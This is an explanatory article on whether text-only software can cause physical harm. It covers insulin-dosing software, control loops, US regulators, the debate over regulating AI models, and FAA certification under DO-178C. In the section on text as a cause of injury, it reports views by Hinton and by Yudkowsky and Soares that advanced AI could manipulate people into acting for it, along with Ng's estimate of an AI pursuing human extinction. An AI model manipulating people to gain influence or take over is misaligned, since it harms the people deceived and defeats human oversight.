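# Can text-only software cause physical harm? How aviation, medical and vehicle regulators oversee software

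## How a program's output becomes a physical effect

Text-only software outputs words, numbers or code for a reader and has no direct link to equipment. Examples include a chatbot that answers medical questions and a web page that converts pounds to kilograms. Some people hold that such programs cannot injure anyone, and that safety review belongs where code controls aircraft, vehicles or medical devices. Others answer that text causes injury through the people who follow it and the machines that execute it. Much of the disagreement is about what happens between a program producing an output and something physical moving. In the United States, three agencies oversee most of the software in aircraft, medical devices and road vehicles: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), respectively.

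### The control loop

Engineers use a control loop to describe how a program's output becomes a physical effect. A controller has a goal for a physical process, such as keeping a patient's blood sugar within a range. It also has a model of the process, which is an estimate of its current state. The controller compares this estimate with the goal and sends a signal to an actuator, such as a motor, valve or brake, which turns the signal into physical action. Sensors measure the result, the controller updates its model, and the cycle repeats. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to finding the causes of accidents in complex systems, bases its method on loops of this kind.

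A person can fill any position in the scheme. For example, a nurse acts as a sensor when reading a thermometer and as an actuator when pushing the plunger of a syringe.

Many accidents start with a wrong model of the system being controlled. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020), a set of lecture slides, describes a Learjet 60 that crashed in South Carolina in September 2008. A tire exploded during takeoff and damaged the sensors on the landing gear. The pilots tried to stop and commanded reverse thrust, but by then the computer's model wrongly represented the aircraft as in flight, so the computer ignored the command and increased thrust. The crash destroyed the aircraft. Thomas stresses that the accident had many factors and that the control system worked exactly as its designers intended.

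People can also have a wrong model of the machine they are controlling. When a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in Moscow in 2012, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots assumed that the reversers would open as they always had, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. According to Leveson and Thomas, the engines instead drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

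In both cases the energy came from the engines, and the software supplied only signals. Leveson wrote in *Building safe software* (1986) that computers are "not inherently unsafe", and she has since argued that software can be unsafe only as part of a system.

### One dose at four distances from the patient

A misplaced decimal point might cause a program that calculates insulin doses to output 10 units for a patient who needs 1. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much of it can cause unconsciousness or death. How much harm the error can cause depends on where the output goes next.

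A developer might run the program in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits which files, networks and devices a program can reach. According to *Sandbox*, a glossary page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an application in a sandbox usually cannot access the file system or the network. The faulty program therefore cannot send its 10 units to a pump, even if someone has written code to do so. The number appears on a screen, and the loop stops there because there is no actuator. But a sandbox does not control what a reader does with the output. If a colleague with diabetes reads the figure and injects 10 units, the colleague is in danger even though every restriction has worked.

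When the same code runs on a hospital ward, a nurse reads "10 units", fills a syringe and injects it. The nurse is now the actuator, and also a second controller with a separate model of the patient, so a nurse who remembers that yesterday's dose was 1 unit may stop and question the dose. Engineers call this advisory software, which recommends an action and leaves a person to carry it out. It is still text-only software, because "text-only" describes where the output goes and "advisory" describes what the output is for.

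Products of this sort are on the market. The FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) set up a category for software that takes in glucose readings and recommends changes to a patient's insulin, after the company DreaMed Diabetes applied to sell its Advisor Pro. The rule forbids makers to intend such software for automated dosing, so a person always stands between the recommendation and the drug. The agency nevertheless listed low blood sugar from an erroneous recommendation among the risks, along with poor clinical decisions by someone who misreads the result. Makers must supply data showing that users can understand the recommendations and interpret them properly. (The FDA grades text outputs: software that only organizes past glucose readings and recommends nothing needs no advance notification, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous glucose monitor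 data management system* (2019).)

In a third arrangement, software sends the dose to a machine, which waits for a person's approval. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes how this works for drugs given through a vein at Parkview Health, a group of 11 hospitals in the American Midwest. A nurse scans a barcode, and the electronic health record sends the order, which a pharmacist has already approved, to the infusion pump. The settings appear already filled in on the pump's screen, so the nurse only has to review and accept them before a motor moves the drug.

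If the nurse accepts the wrong figure, the pump may still flag it. Pumps of this type contain embedded software, which is built into a machine and helps run it. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* explains that this software alerts the user when the programmed dose falls outside limits the hospital has set. The alert will occur only if 10 units is outside those limits, and 10 units is an ordinary dose for many patients.

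Letting software control the motor more directly may make a system safer, though the evidence, which comes from infusion pumps, is thin. Typing settings by hand causes mistakes, and Giuliano and colleagues report that automatic programming reduces keystrokes by about 86%. *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability* (Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, 2025) found only three studies that compared hospitals before and after they linked pumps to patient records. Errors of the kind a link could prevent fell by 15.4% in one study and 54.8% in another; the third did not report them separately. All the reviewers work for Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps, and none of the studies measured injuries to patients. The hospitals also counted errors very differently. Before the change, one study recorded errors in 41% of infusions and another in 0.027%.

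Linking pumps to other software also adds ways to fail. At Parkview, upgrades to the pharmacy and record systems, which do not drive any motor themselves, stopped the pumps' rate field from filling in. Automatic programming failed more than 900 times in two weeks before staff traced the cause.

The last arrangement involves no nurse. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers software that calculates doses from glucose readings and commands a pump to deliver them. The patient's wearable glucose monitor is the sensor, the pump is the actuator, and the loop runs day and night. A tenfold error reaches the patient without anyone reading it first. Feedback offers some protection because the monitor detects the fall in blood sugar and the program can suspend delivery, but insulin already in the body cannot be removed.

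The FDA normally requires the controller to accept readings only from monitors that the agency has cleared and to command only cleared pumps. The controller must keep operating safely when data arrive outside the expected bounds. It must also store the commands it issues and the confirmations it receives, so that investigators can later find out which part went wrong.

A program's physical effect depends less on where its code runs than on what it can command. Medtronic's SmartGuard dosing software runs in the insulin pump's own firmware, according to a clearance document republished by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy. Tidepool Loop does a similar job as a mobile app, and it shows how narrow the gap between advice and control can be. The app automatically raises, lowers and suspends the patient's background insulin, according to *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated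 insulin dosing* (2023), a news item from the American College of Physicians. When it predicts that glucose will rise past a threshold, it can also recommend an extra correction dose, which it delivers only after the user confirms.

### Hazard, severity and reliability

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to injury or loss under some conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. Whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. The plant's engineers cannot control either, so they concentrate on the release. In the insulin example, the hazard is that a patient is receiving more insulin than the body needs. Whether this causes injury depends on factors such as whether the patient has just eaten or is asleep. The designer cannot control these factors but can cap the dose.

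Severity is how bad the injury would be, and probability is how likely the injury is. Neither is much use alone. A badly aligned column on the nurse's screen might appear every day and hurt nobody. The program might produce a tenfold overdose only once in 10,000 calculations, but a hospital that runs it 200 times a day would get this error about every 50 days.

Leveson's 1986 paper argued that developers cannot prevent every failure but that relatively few failures lead to catastrophe, so it proposed starting from those and working backward. Her example is a fault tree for a hospital patient monitor. The event to avoid, the wrong treatment, is at the top. Below it are the events that could cause it, alone or in combination, including a computer that fails to raise an alarm, a nurse who does not respond to one, and a doctor who set the wrong limits. The analysis treats people, like hardware,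 as parts of the system. Systems that need this kind of analysis are safety-critical, meaning that their failure can kill or seriously injure people. Leveson's definition also includes damage to property and the environment.

Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires over a given period. It differs from safety because a perfectly reliable component can still contribute to a fatal accident. If the dose program multiplies body weight in kilograms by a fixed factor but the hospital's scale reports pounds, a 70-kilogram patient registers as 154 and the program returns 2.2 times the right dose every time, with no fault in the scale or the code. Leveson and Thomas report a real loss of this type, that of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. Its legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected those signals but did not include them in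 the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 meters above the surface.

An unreliable system can also be fairly safe if it fails in a harmless way, a design engineers call fail-safe. An insulin pump that stops and sounds an alarm at every doubtful reading would annoy its user but deliver few overdoses. Stopping is only safe for a while, though, because a patient who goes too long without insulin becomes seriously ill. The FDA therefore lists loss of communication between devices as a separate risk for automatic dosing and requires evidence that safe therapy continues when the connection drops.

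### Three ways a regulator can intervene

The FAA approves aircraft before anyone may sell them for ordinary use. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases, in which the agency sets the rules a design must meet, agrees on how the maker will demonstrate compliance, and oversees ground and flight tests. The agency then approves the design with a type certificate and the manufacturing with a production certificate. FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that a maker with a production certificate can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds without showing anything further.

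The FDA, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, is responsible for the safety and effectiveness of drugs, medical devices and other products. It too reviews many products before sale, including software that recommends insulin doses and software that delivers them.

NHTSA, by contrast, issues no approvals, as its *OVSC Mission* states. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA (2020) describes as a minimum threshold of performance, and the law requires manufacturers to certify that their own vehicles comply. This is called self-certification, which can be confusing because certification usually means a regulator's formal finding that a product meets safety requirements before anyone uses it. Each year since 1968, NHTSA has bought new vehicles from dealerships and paid independent laboratories to test them.

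A vehicle or piece of equipment can be recalled after sale if either the manufacturer or NHTSA determines that it creates an unreasonable safety risk or does not meet a standard. The manufacturer must then repair it, replace it or refund the buyer, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*. The agency handled nearly 900 recalls in 2020, covering more than 55 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. The manufacturer's duty is the same for mechanical, electrical and software defects, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle safety issue we want to hear from you*.

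The choice among these methods determines who gets the first chance to find the misplaced decimal point. Approval before sale lets an outside examiner look for it before any patient is exposed, but delays sound products as well as faulty ones. Self-certification relies on the maker, who knows the code best but has an interest in selling it. A recall can begin only after somebody notices the defect, and by then patients may already have received the wrong dose.

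## The main views on whether text-only software is dangerous

People disagree about whether anyone should have to look for that decimal point when the program only prints its answer. The disagreement sharpened after 2022, when lawmakers began drafting rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that others build products on. Much of what each side has written about text therefore comes from arguments about AI bills, especially California's SB 1047 of 2024. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, wanted developers to test the largest models for extremely hazardous capabilities before releasing them.

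### Text is harmless until something acts on it

The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng compares AI to the electric motor. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, from late 2023, he calls the motor a technology and the blender or electric car that contains it an application. A model that sits in a company's data center, out of customers' reach, is also technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when engineers build it into software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis, and a regulator can then ask what might go wrong. Ng thinks a model's size is as poor a guide to its risk as horsepower is to a motor's, since even a 2-horsepower motor can run machinery in a bioweapons lab.

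Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) extends the comparison to liability. It argues that if a law held motor makers responsible for every harmful use, they would shut down or build motors too weak to be useful, which would stop the production of dialysis machines as well as guided bombs.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research lab Answer.AI, wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that models "can only calculate numbers" and become useful when someone connects them to a system that can do something. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he printed the first ten numbers of Llama 3 70b, a Meta model, to show how little they do by themselves. Running the model multiplies such numbers with others that stand for words and produces another list of numbers. Howard distinguishes releasing a model, which means handing over its numbers and code, from deploying it,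 which means running a system that uses them, and argues that harm can follow only from deployment.

Konstantine Arkoudas writes in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that nobody regulates a high school student's tic-tac-toe program, because nothing important depends on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees software in reactors, the FAA software in aircraft and the FDA software in medical devices, each with rules suited to its field. Arkoudas considers a single "FDA for algorithms" covering all risky code completely impractical. The law forbids killing people with knives but doesn't restrict making them, and Arkoudas thinks it should treat code the same way.

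These arguments share the premise that injury usually takes energy or a toxic substance, and that a number on a screen has neither. The premise is true, but it also applies to autopilot software, which sends only signals and which Arkoudas thinks governments are right to examine. A motor responds to the autopilot automatically, whereas a person decides whether to act on what a chatbot says. The arguments therefore depend on how well that person screens the chatbot's output.

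Another premise is that risk depends on context the software does not have. Ng cites an essay that argues this, *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. A phishing email to an employee might mention an approaching deadline and include a request to open an attachment. Nothing in the wording is malicious, because the danger is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A model could therefore reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defenses placed where attacks arrive, for example in email scanners.

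Some harmful acts also take many steps after someone reads the instructions. A would-be bioterrorist who knows how to make a pathogen must still obtain the materials, grow the cells without getting infected, and spread the result. Ng compares this with asking ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal. The advice to find a good coach and train hard is sound, but winning is still very hard. Injecting 10 units of insulin, by contrast, takes a few seconds, and a person who asks about a dose probably already has the drug.

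The phishing example also depends on a user who conceals their purpose, whereas a patient who asks how much insulin to inject states the purpose in the question. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize the difference and exclude reliance on flawed medical or legal advice from their argument. They say that studying models makes sense for understanding those harms.

The last premise is that makers cannot foresee every use. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024) likens a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, whose developers could never promise that nobody would use them for harm. People can also change a model after its release. Howard describes how outside developers trained the Chinese model Qwen 2 further, for about 0.03% of the original training time, after which it called Taiwan a sovereign state instead of an inseparable part of China. In *Regulate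 AI Applications, Not Technology* (2024), Ng adds that a model asked to help write a product review cannot distinguish a real customer from a spammer. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that tests before release have the same limit, because nobody can predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the testers approved the system.

Others accept this premise but draw the opposite conclusion. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told Canadian legislators that nobody can count the uses of a tool like ChatGPT, which might be used in health care today and space exploration tomorrow. He argued that regulating these uses one at a time is therefore a losing game of "whac-a-mole", at least for the most extreme risks, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

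Neither Ng nor Howard says that a chatbot cannot hurt anyone. Howard writes that a deployed model can cause harm, counts ChatGPT as a deployment, and attributes suicides to Robodebt, an automated welfare scheme in Australia. Ng lists bad medical advice among the harms a model of any size could cause. In the same statement, however, Ng describes the risk from a medical device as life-or-death and the risk from a chat system as misinformation.

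These writers disagree about who should examine a chatbot. Howard would have kept much of the California bill but applied it to deployed systems instead of released models, which would bring the largest chatbots under it. Ng would base requirements on an application's nature and reach, so a company whose chatbot has 100 million users would face more requirements than a research project with 100 users. Arkoudas would leave the work to the agency for each industry, but a chatbot that answers questions about medicine, tax and car repair does not fit clearly under any of them.

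Both Ng and Howard work in the industry that such rules would govern. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* notes that Ng has a stake in several AI start-ups. Ng accuses large AI companies of playing up the dangers to keep out competitors, and nonprofits of doing so to raise money.

### Text as a cause of injury

The opposing view is that a program's text is one of the causes of an injury if someone relied on it and came to harm, or if a machine carried it out and hurt someone. Like the program, a pharmacist who writes the wrong dose on a label releases no energy, but any account of the resulting overdose would include the label.

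Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made this argument about machines smarter than people at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference in May 2023, shortly after leaving Google. He said such machines will have learned to manipulate people from all the novels ever written and from Machiavelli. Fortune (2023) reported him as saying that even if they cannot pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". He added that someone who can manipulate people can "invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself", according to MIT Sloan.

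Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superhuman AI, object on ethical grounds to a proposal to use such a system only for talking. They also write, in If Anyone Builds It's *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, that a sufficiently persuasive AI "could perhaps persuade almost anyone of almost anything". If they are right, limiting a system to conversation removes little of the danger.

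Ng's Senate statement estimates the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a century by multiplying three probabilities. A leading AI system would have to adopt that goal (less than 0.1% likely, in Ng's judgment), other AI systems would have to fail to stop it (less than 1%), and it would have to gain the means, perhaps by manipulating people into using nuclear weapons (less than 1%). The result is less than 1 chance in 10 million. Ng presents the figures to illustrate the method, and the result is only as reliable as the three guesses. Hinton would presumably put the last one much higher. Neither forecast helps much with the narrower question of whether a program with no goals could harm a patient by displaying a wrong dose.

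Patient-safety specialists focus on products that people already use. ECRI, an independent organization that studies the safety of medical technology, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* says that chatbots can provide valuable help, but that false or misleading answers could significantly harm patients. Nobody has validated these tools for health care, and regulators do not treat them as medical devices.

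ECRI also cites an analysis by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which found that more than 40 million people use the chatbot for health information every day. The figure weakens the argument that makers cannot foresee how people will use a general tool, because OpenAI has counted the people who use ChatGPT this way, even though it cannot list every use.

The specialists do not dispute that chatbots are general tools. *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2026) quotes Rob Schluth, who works on device safety at ECRI, as saying in a January 2026 webcast, "They're not medical devices". Arkoudas would see that as a reason to leave the software alone and deal with particular harmful uses, whereas ECRI sees it as part of the hazard, because patients and clinicians rely on the answers even though nobody has checked that they are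 fit for the purpose.

ECRI's list reflects its judgment about where hospitals should look next and does not show how many people chatbots have injured. ECRI draws on member surveys, published research, its own device tests and incident investigations. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI then selects the hazards it considers most urgent, which are not necessarily those that cause the most frequent or severe incidents. Chatbots rank first, above syringes and tubing that staff connect to the wrong line (fifth) and security flaws in old medical devices (eighth).

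Machines can also act on text. Suppose the dosing program still only prints "10 units", but an engineer in another department writes a short script that reads the printed line and sends the number to an infusion pump. The dosing program's output now controls a motor, and its developer may not know. A program can therefore stop counting as text-only without any change to its code.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

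Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, she concludes that nobody can judge the safety of software without looking at the system it belongs to. She accepts that software cannot catch fire or explode, and that it "simply releases bits" rather than energy.

The column's example is a pair of European rockets, Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. The software in Ariane 4's inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's orientation and movement, was "perfectly safe in that launcher". Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, which exploded about 40 seconds after ignition on its first flight in June 1996. The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster than the old one, so a value that depended on this speed became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The reference system shut down and sent out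 a diagnostic message. The main flight computer treated the message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

Leveson uses the example of a gun to make the same point. Firing it in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, endangers nobody, but firing it in a crowded mall may kill someone, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places.

Engineers therefore cannot prove that a whole system is safe by proving each part safe by itself. They have to start from a hazard and work backward to what each part must never do, as in Leveson's fault tree for the patient monitor. The parts include people, so Leveson prefers the term "cyber-human-physical" systems to the standard "cyber-physical". Even an aircraft described as unmanned usually has a human controller on the ground.

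More testing does not solve the problem. TCAS, the equipment that helps airliners avoid colliding, has an estimated 10^40 possible states, far too many to test. Even if engineers could test them all, they would learn only whether the program meets its requirements, and Leveson says the requirements themselves were inadequate in the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen. Those are only the accidents that came to her attention during her career, so they do not prove that coding errors never kill. The Ariane loss is also consistent with her observation, because the requirements for the reused software did not cover Ariane 5's flight path.

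The case for regulating uses rests on the same premise as Leveson's column. Ng makes her point about components when he writes that examining the motor cannot show whether a blender is safe. Howard's point that numbers do nothing alone is the same as hers about bits. Carnegie Mellon University lecture slides for machine learning students contain the same idea: "Safety is a system concept".

But if calling a program dangerous requires examining the system around it, so does calling it harmless, and "it only outputs text" describes only one component of that system. Howard is consistent on this point, writing that models are neither safe nor unsafe. The broader claim that text-only software cannot hurt anyone fails because a program's safety depends on who will read the text or which machine will receive it.

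Leveson's reasoning also counts against those who want regulators to approve models separately from the systems that use them. An agency that tested a foundation model and certified it as safe would be like an engineer who had seen the software work only on Ariane 4. Customers would then put the model into systems the agency had never examined.

Leveson's method is hard to apply to general chatbots because it needs a defined system and someone responsible for its hazards. A hospital that buys dosing software has both. When a person at home asks a chatbot about insulin, the system consists of the chatbot, the person and whatever insulin they have, and nobody has written safety requirements for that combination. Leveson's column is mainly about software that controls physical equipment and does not discuss who should write them.

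### Where the views part

Much of the dispute is about whether a human reader is a safeguard. Howard says that deployed systems should generally include human oversight, which assumes that people will catch some of the errors. Leveson's work gives a reason for caution, since many accidents start with a wrong model of the situation, and wrong text can give its reader one. The nurse who remembers yesterday's dose can compare it with the figure of 10 units, but a newly diagnosed patient may have nothing to compare that figure with. Even the nurse may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation despite other evidence that it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by giving people faulty advice and counting how many act on it.

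Whether text alone has already injured people is a factual question, but the answer depends on what counts as a cause. ECRI describes possible harm, while Howard writes about deaths that have already occurred. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain is often already ill, so an investigator has to work out what the person would have done without the reply. Arkoudas claims that errors in conventional software have done far more damage than AI. That may well be true, but it is not evidence that text is harmless, since some conventional software also outputs only text.

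The views also differ on how closely text is now tied to machines. In a 2023 essay, Howard proposed that anyone who connects an automated AI system to sensitive infrastructure should have to disclose it, and that some connections should require safety checks and audits in advance. This works best when somebody decides to make each connection and can report it. But an AI agent, which carries out tasks in steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, may make many connections during one job. The care human readers take also matters less as more text goes straight to other programs.

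People who agree on all of this can still disagree about where review should happen. Ng and Arkoudas favor reviewing software at the point of use, meaning the product and setting in which it can physically affect someone. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either across the board. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose remarks are also on openparliament.ca, would require companies to show independent, government-appointed experts that the benefits of their AI outweigh the harms.

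In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, the policy analyst Dean Ball highlights another writer's argument that regulating only by use or risk may sound friendlier to markets but often produces far broader rules. In a 2025 piece for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan instead propose that frontier AI law regulate large developers as companies, much as American law already regulates banks and insurers.

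## How the FAA certifies software in aircraft

The FAA examines software as part of approving an aircraft or a piece of equipment, rather than certifying it separately. It starts from what would happen to people if the software went wrong. This method resembles the one Leveson recommends, and it applies equally to programs that move something and programs that only display something. For example, an airliner's seat-back screens and the warning display in front of its pilots both output words and pictures, but the warning display may get a great deal of review while the seat-back screens get almost none.

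### From a failure to a probability target

For airliners, certification starts with section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers equipment and systems. The FAA set the section's basic criteria in 1970 and rewrote them in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 26 of that year. The worse a failure's consequences would be, the rarer the manufacturer must show it to be.

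Early in the design, the manufacturer carries out a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped working or worked incorrectly. They do this before deciding how to build the function, so the assessment does not depend on whether software will perform it. Both kinds of failure matter for a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft on the runway. If the reverser fails to open after landing, the aircraft needs a longer distance to stop, but if it opens in flight, the pilots may lose control. The 2024 rule therefore lets makers of reversers meant only for the ground either show that the airplane could still fly and land safely with a reverser open, or assume that it could not and meet the requirements for the worst kind of failure.

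Engineers then place each failure in one of five categories, based on its effects. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on the rule, defines the categories. Failures in the lowest category have no effect on safety. A minor failure slightly increases the crew's workload or causes some discomfort. A major failure increases the workload significantly or causes physical distress, possibly with injuries. A hazardous failure may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, or overload the pilots so badly that they can't be relied on to do their jobs. A catastrophic failure kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

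Engineers also have to consider combinations of failures, because two that are each minor or major may together be hazardous or catastrophic.

Each category has a limit on the average probability of the failure per hour of flight. The table also lists the software requirements for each category.

| Failure category | Highest probability per flight hour | Design assurance level | DO-178C objectives | Structural coverage |
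|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | Each condition shown to matter |
| Hazardous | about 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every decision goes both ways |
| Major | about 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement runs |
| Minor | about 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | None |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | None | None |

A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. No test program can demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion flight hours, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. The FAA gives an example in which one failure can go unnoticed and a second then causes a catastrophe. If the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and the second occurs once in a million flight hours, the combination meets the target of 1 in a billion.

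The calculation alone is not enough, because the assumptions behind it may be wrong. The FAA rule also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

### Why software has a level instead of a failure rate

Records from thousands of hydraulic pumps show how often they wear out. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in a program will recur every time the circumstances that trigger it arise, and nobody can look up how often that will be. Hayhurst (2001), a NASA tutorial on testing aviation software, notes that statistical methods that work for physical devices do not work for programs.

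Nobody can test every state of a complex system, so the FAA lets manufacturers rely on development assurance instead. This is evidence that they specified, wrote and checked the system with a degree of care that matches the harm it could do. For software, that degree of care is called the design assurance level. *Software and AEH Updates* (Ocker, 2023), a set of FAA slides, matches level A to catastrophic failures, B to hazardous, C to major, D to minor and E to failures with no effect.

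A level is therefore a grade for the development process, and nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The required level also depends on the aircraft. According to Ocker, FAA policy for some small aircraft allows level C software even where a failure would be catastrophic.

Passenger entertainment usually falls under level E, as *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains. The maker still has to justify that classification and show that the equipment cannot harm anything else, for example by catching fire or disturbing another system, but nobody has to check whether the film listings are correct.

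The FAA treats the loss of a failure warning to the pilots as a failure in its own right, and classifies it as major by default. If an unannounced failure would be catastrophic, the chance of that failure and its warning failing together must be below about 1 in a billion per hour. The FAA also considers unwanted warnings, because they distract the crew. These rules long predate the debate over chatbots. Under them, a program that only displays a message can need almost as much scrutiny as the equipment it monitors, because pilots will act on the message.

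### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. RTCA, a US standards organization, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same text as ED-12C. It is a private standard, not a law. The FAA recognizes it in Advisory Circular 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), as an acceptable means of compliance "but not the only means". A company may propose another method, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow the standard in all applicable respects.

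The standard lists objectives, and the company decides how to meet them. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the counts in the table above, which are 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. The largest increase is from D to C, the lowest level at which a failure can injure people. Level A has two more objectives than level B, but it also requires stricter testing and more checking by independent people.

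The company first writes plans, including one that explains to the FAA how it intends to meet the objectives. Engineers then write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and derive from them low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. Programmers use the low-level requirements to write source code, and a compiler turns it into the object code that runs on the aircraft. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) describes how engineers must check the result of each step against the step before it.

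Traceability records connect these steps in both directions. An FAA engineer can start with the requirement "the reverser must stay locked in flight" and find the low-level requirements that implement it, the lines of code and the tests. If none exist, the requirement has been forgotten. The engineer should also be able to trace any line of code back to a requirement, because a line without one does something that nobody asked for.

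Independence means someone other than the author checks the work. A programmer who misreads a requirement will probably repeat the mistake in the test, and the code will pass. The more severe the possible failure, the more objectives require independent verification.

Certification takes time, and its critics often point to the delay. Part of the delay comes from how companies work rather than from the standard, DO-178C. Umer compared two similar projects at one aerospace company. The one that used short development cycles needed 76% less effort per requirement than the one that completed each stage before starting the next, and it still met the level A objectives. Two projects are weak evidence for a figure that large, but they show that DO-178C allows different development methods.

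### How much testing is enough

Engineers working to DO-178C write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. Its main purpose is to find code these tests missed, since such code could do something unintended in flight. If the engineers find a gap, they have to work out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

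Suppose a program unlocks a thrust reverser when the left landing gear registers weight (A) and the right landing gear does too (B), or when a mechanic has switched on a ground-test mode (C). The decision is "(A and B) or C". Each condition can be true (T) or false (F), so there are eight combinations.

Level C software needs statement coverage, meaning that tests must run every statement at least once. One test with weight on both sides and the test mode off, written TTF, runs both the decision and the command that unlocks the reverser.

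Level B adds decision coverage, which requires tests to make each decision come out both true and false. TTF unlocks the reverser and FTF leaves it locked, so these two tests are enough. But if a programmer had typed only "A" and left out the rest, both tests would still pass, even though the program would ignore the right landing gear.

Level A closes this gap by requiring modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Engineers do this by finding pairs of tests that differ in only one condition and produce opposite results. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) calls these independence pairs. Four of the eight combinations are enough to provide a pair for every condition.

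| Test | Left gear (A) | Right gear (B) | Test mode (C) | Reverser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | unlocked |
| FTF | false | true | false | locked |
| TFF | true | false | false | locked |
| TFT | true | false | true | unlocked |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, so they isolate the left gear. TTF and TFF isolate the right gear, and TFF and TFT isolate the test mode. The program that checks only "A" now fails, because it unlocks the reverser on TFF. A program with "or" typed in place of "and" also fails, because it unlocks the reverser on FTF.

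A decision with n separate conditions generally needs at least n + 1 such tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2^n. The saving is small for three conditions, but with 36 the minimum is 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions that large are rare. Hayhurst reproduces a 1995 count of the logic in five level A systems, in which about four-fifths of some 20,000 expressions had a single condition and two expressions had 36 or more.

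Coverage has to come from tests based on the requirements. Hayhurst explains that reading the code and writing inputs to make each line run does not meet the objective. Such tests compare the code with itself, so they cannot reveal that a requirement is missing from the code or that a decision is wrong.

Even full coverage does not show that the requirements are right. The reverser program could keep the reversers shut after a landing too soft to register on both sides, much as happened to the Tupolev in Moscow, and still pass all four tests, because the tests would count "locked" as the correct result.

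### Software that never flies

A compiler is text-only software by the definition used here because its output is code. It runs only on an engineer's computer, but if it mistranslates one instruction, it could put an error into every aircraft of a type, and no programmer would find that error by rereading the source code.

Aviation handles such programs through tool qualification, under a companion standard called DO-330. Whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether engineers check its output. If they test the compiled program thoroughly, they will probably catch the compiler's mistakes, so the compiler may not need qualification. If they rely on a tool to skip or automate a check, they have to show that the tool is reliable enough for that use.

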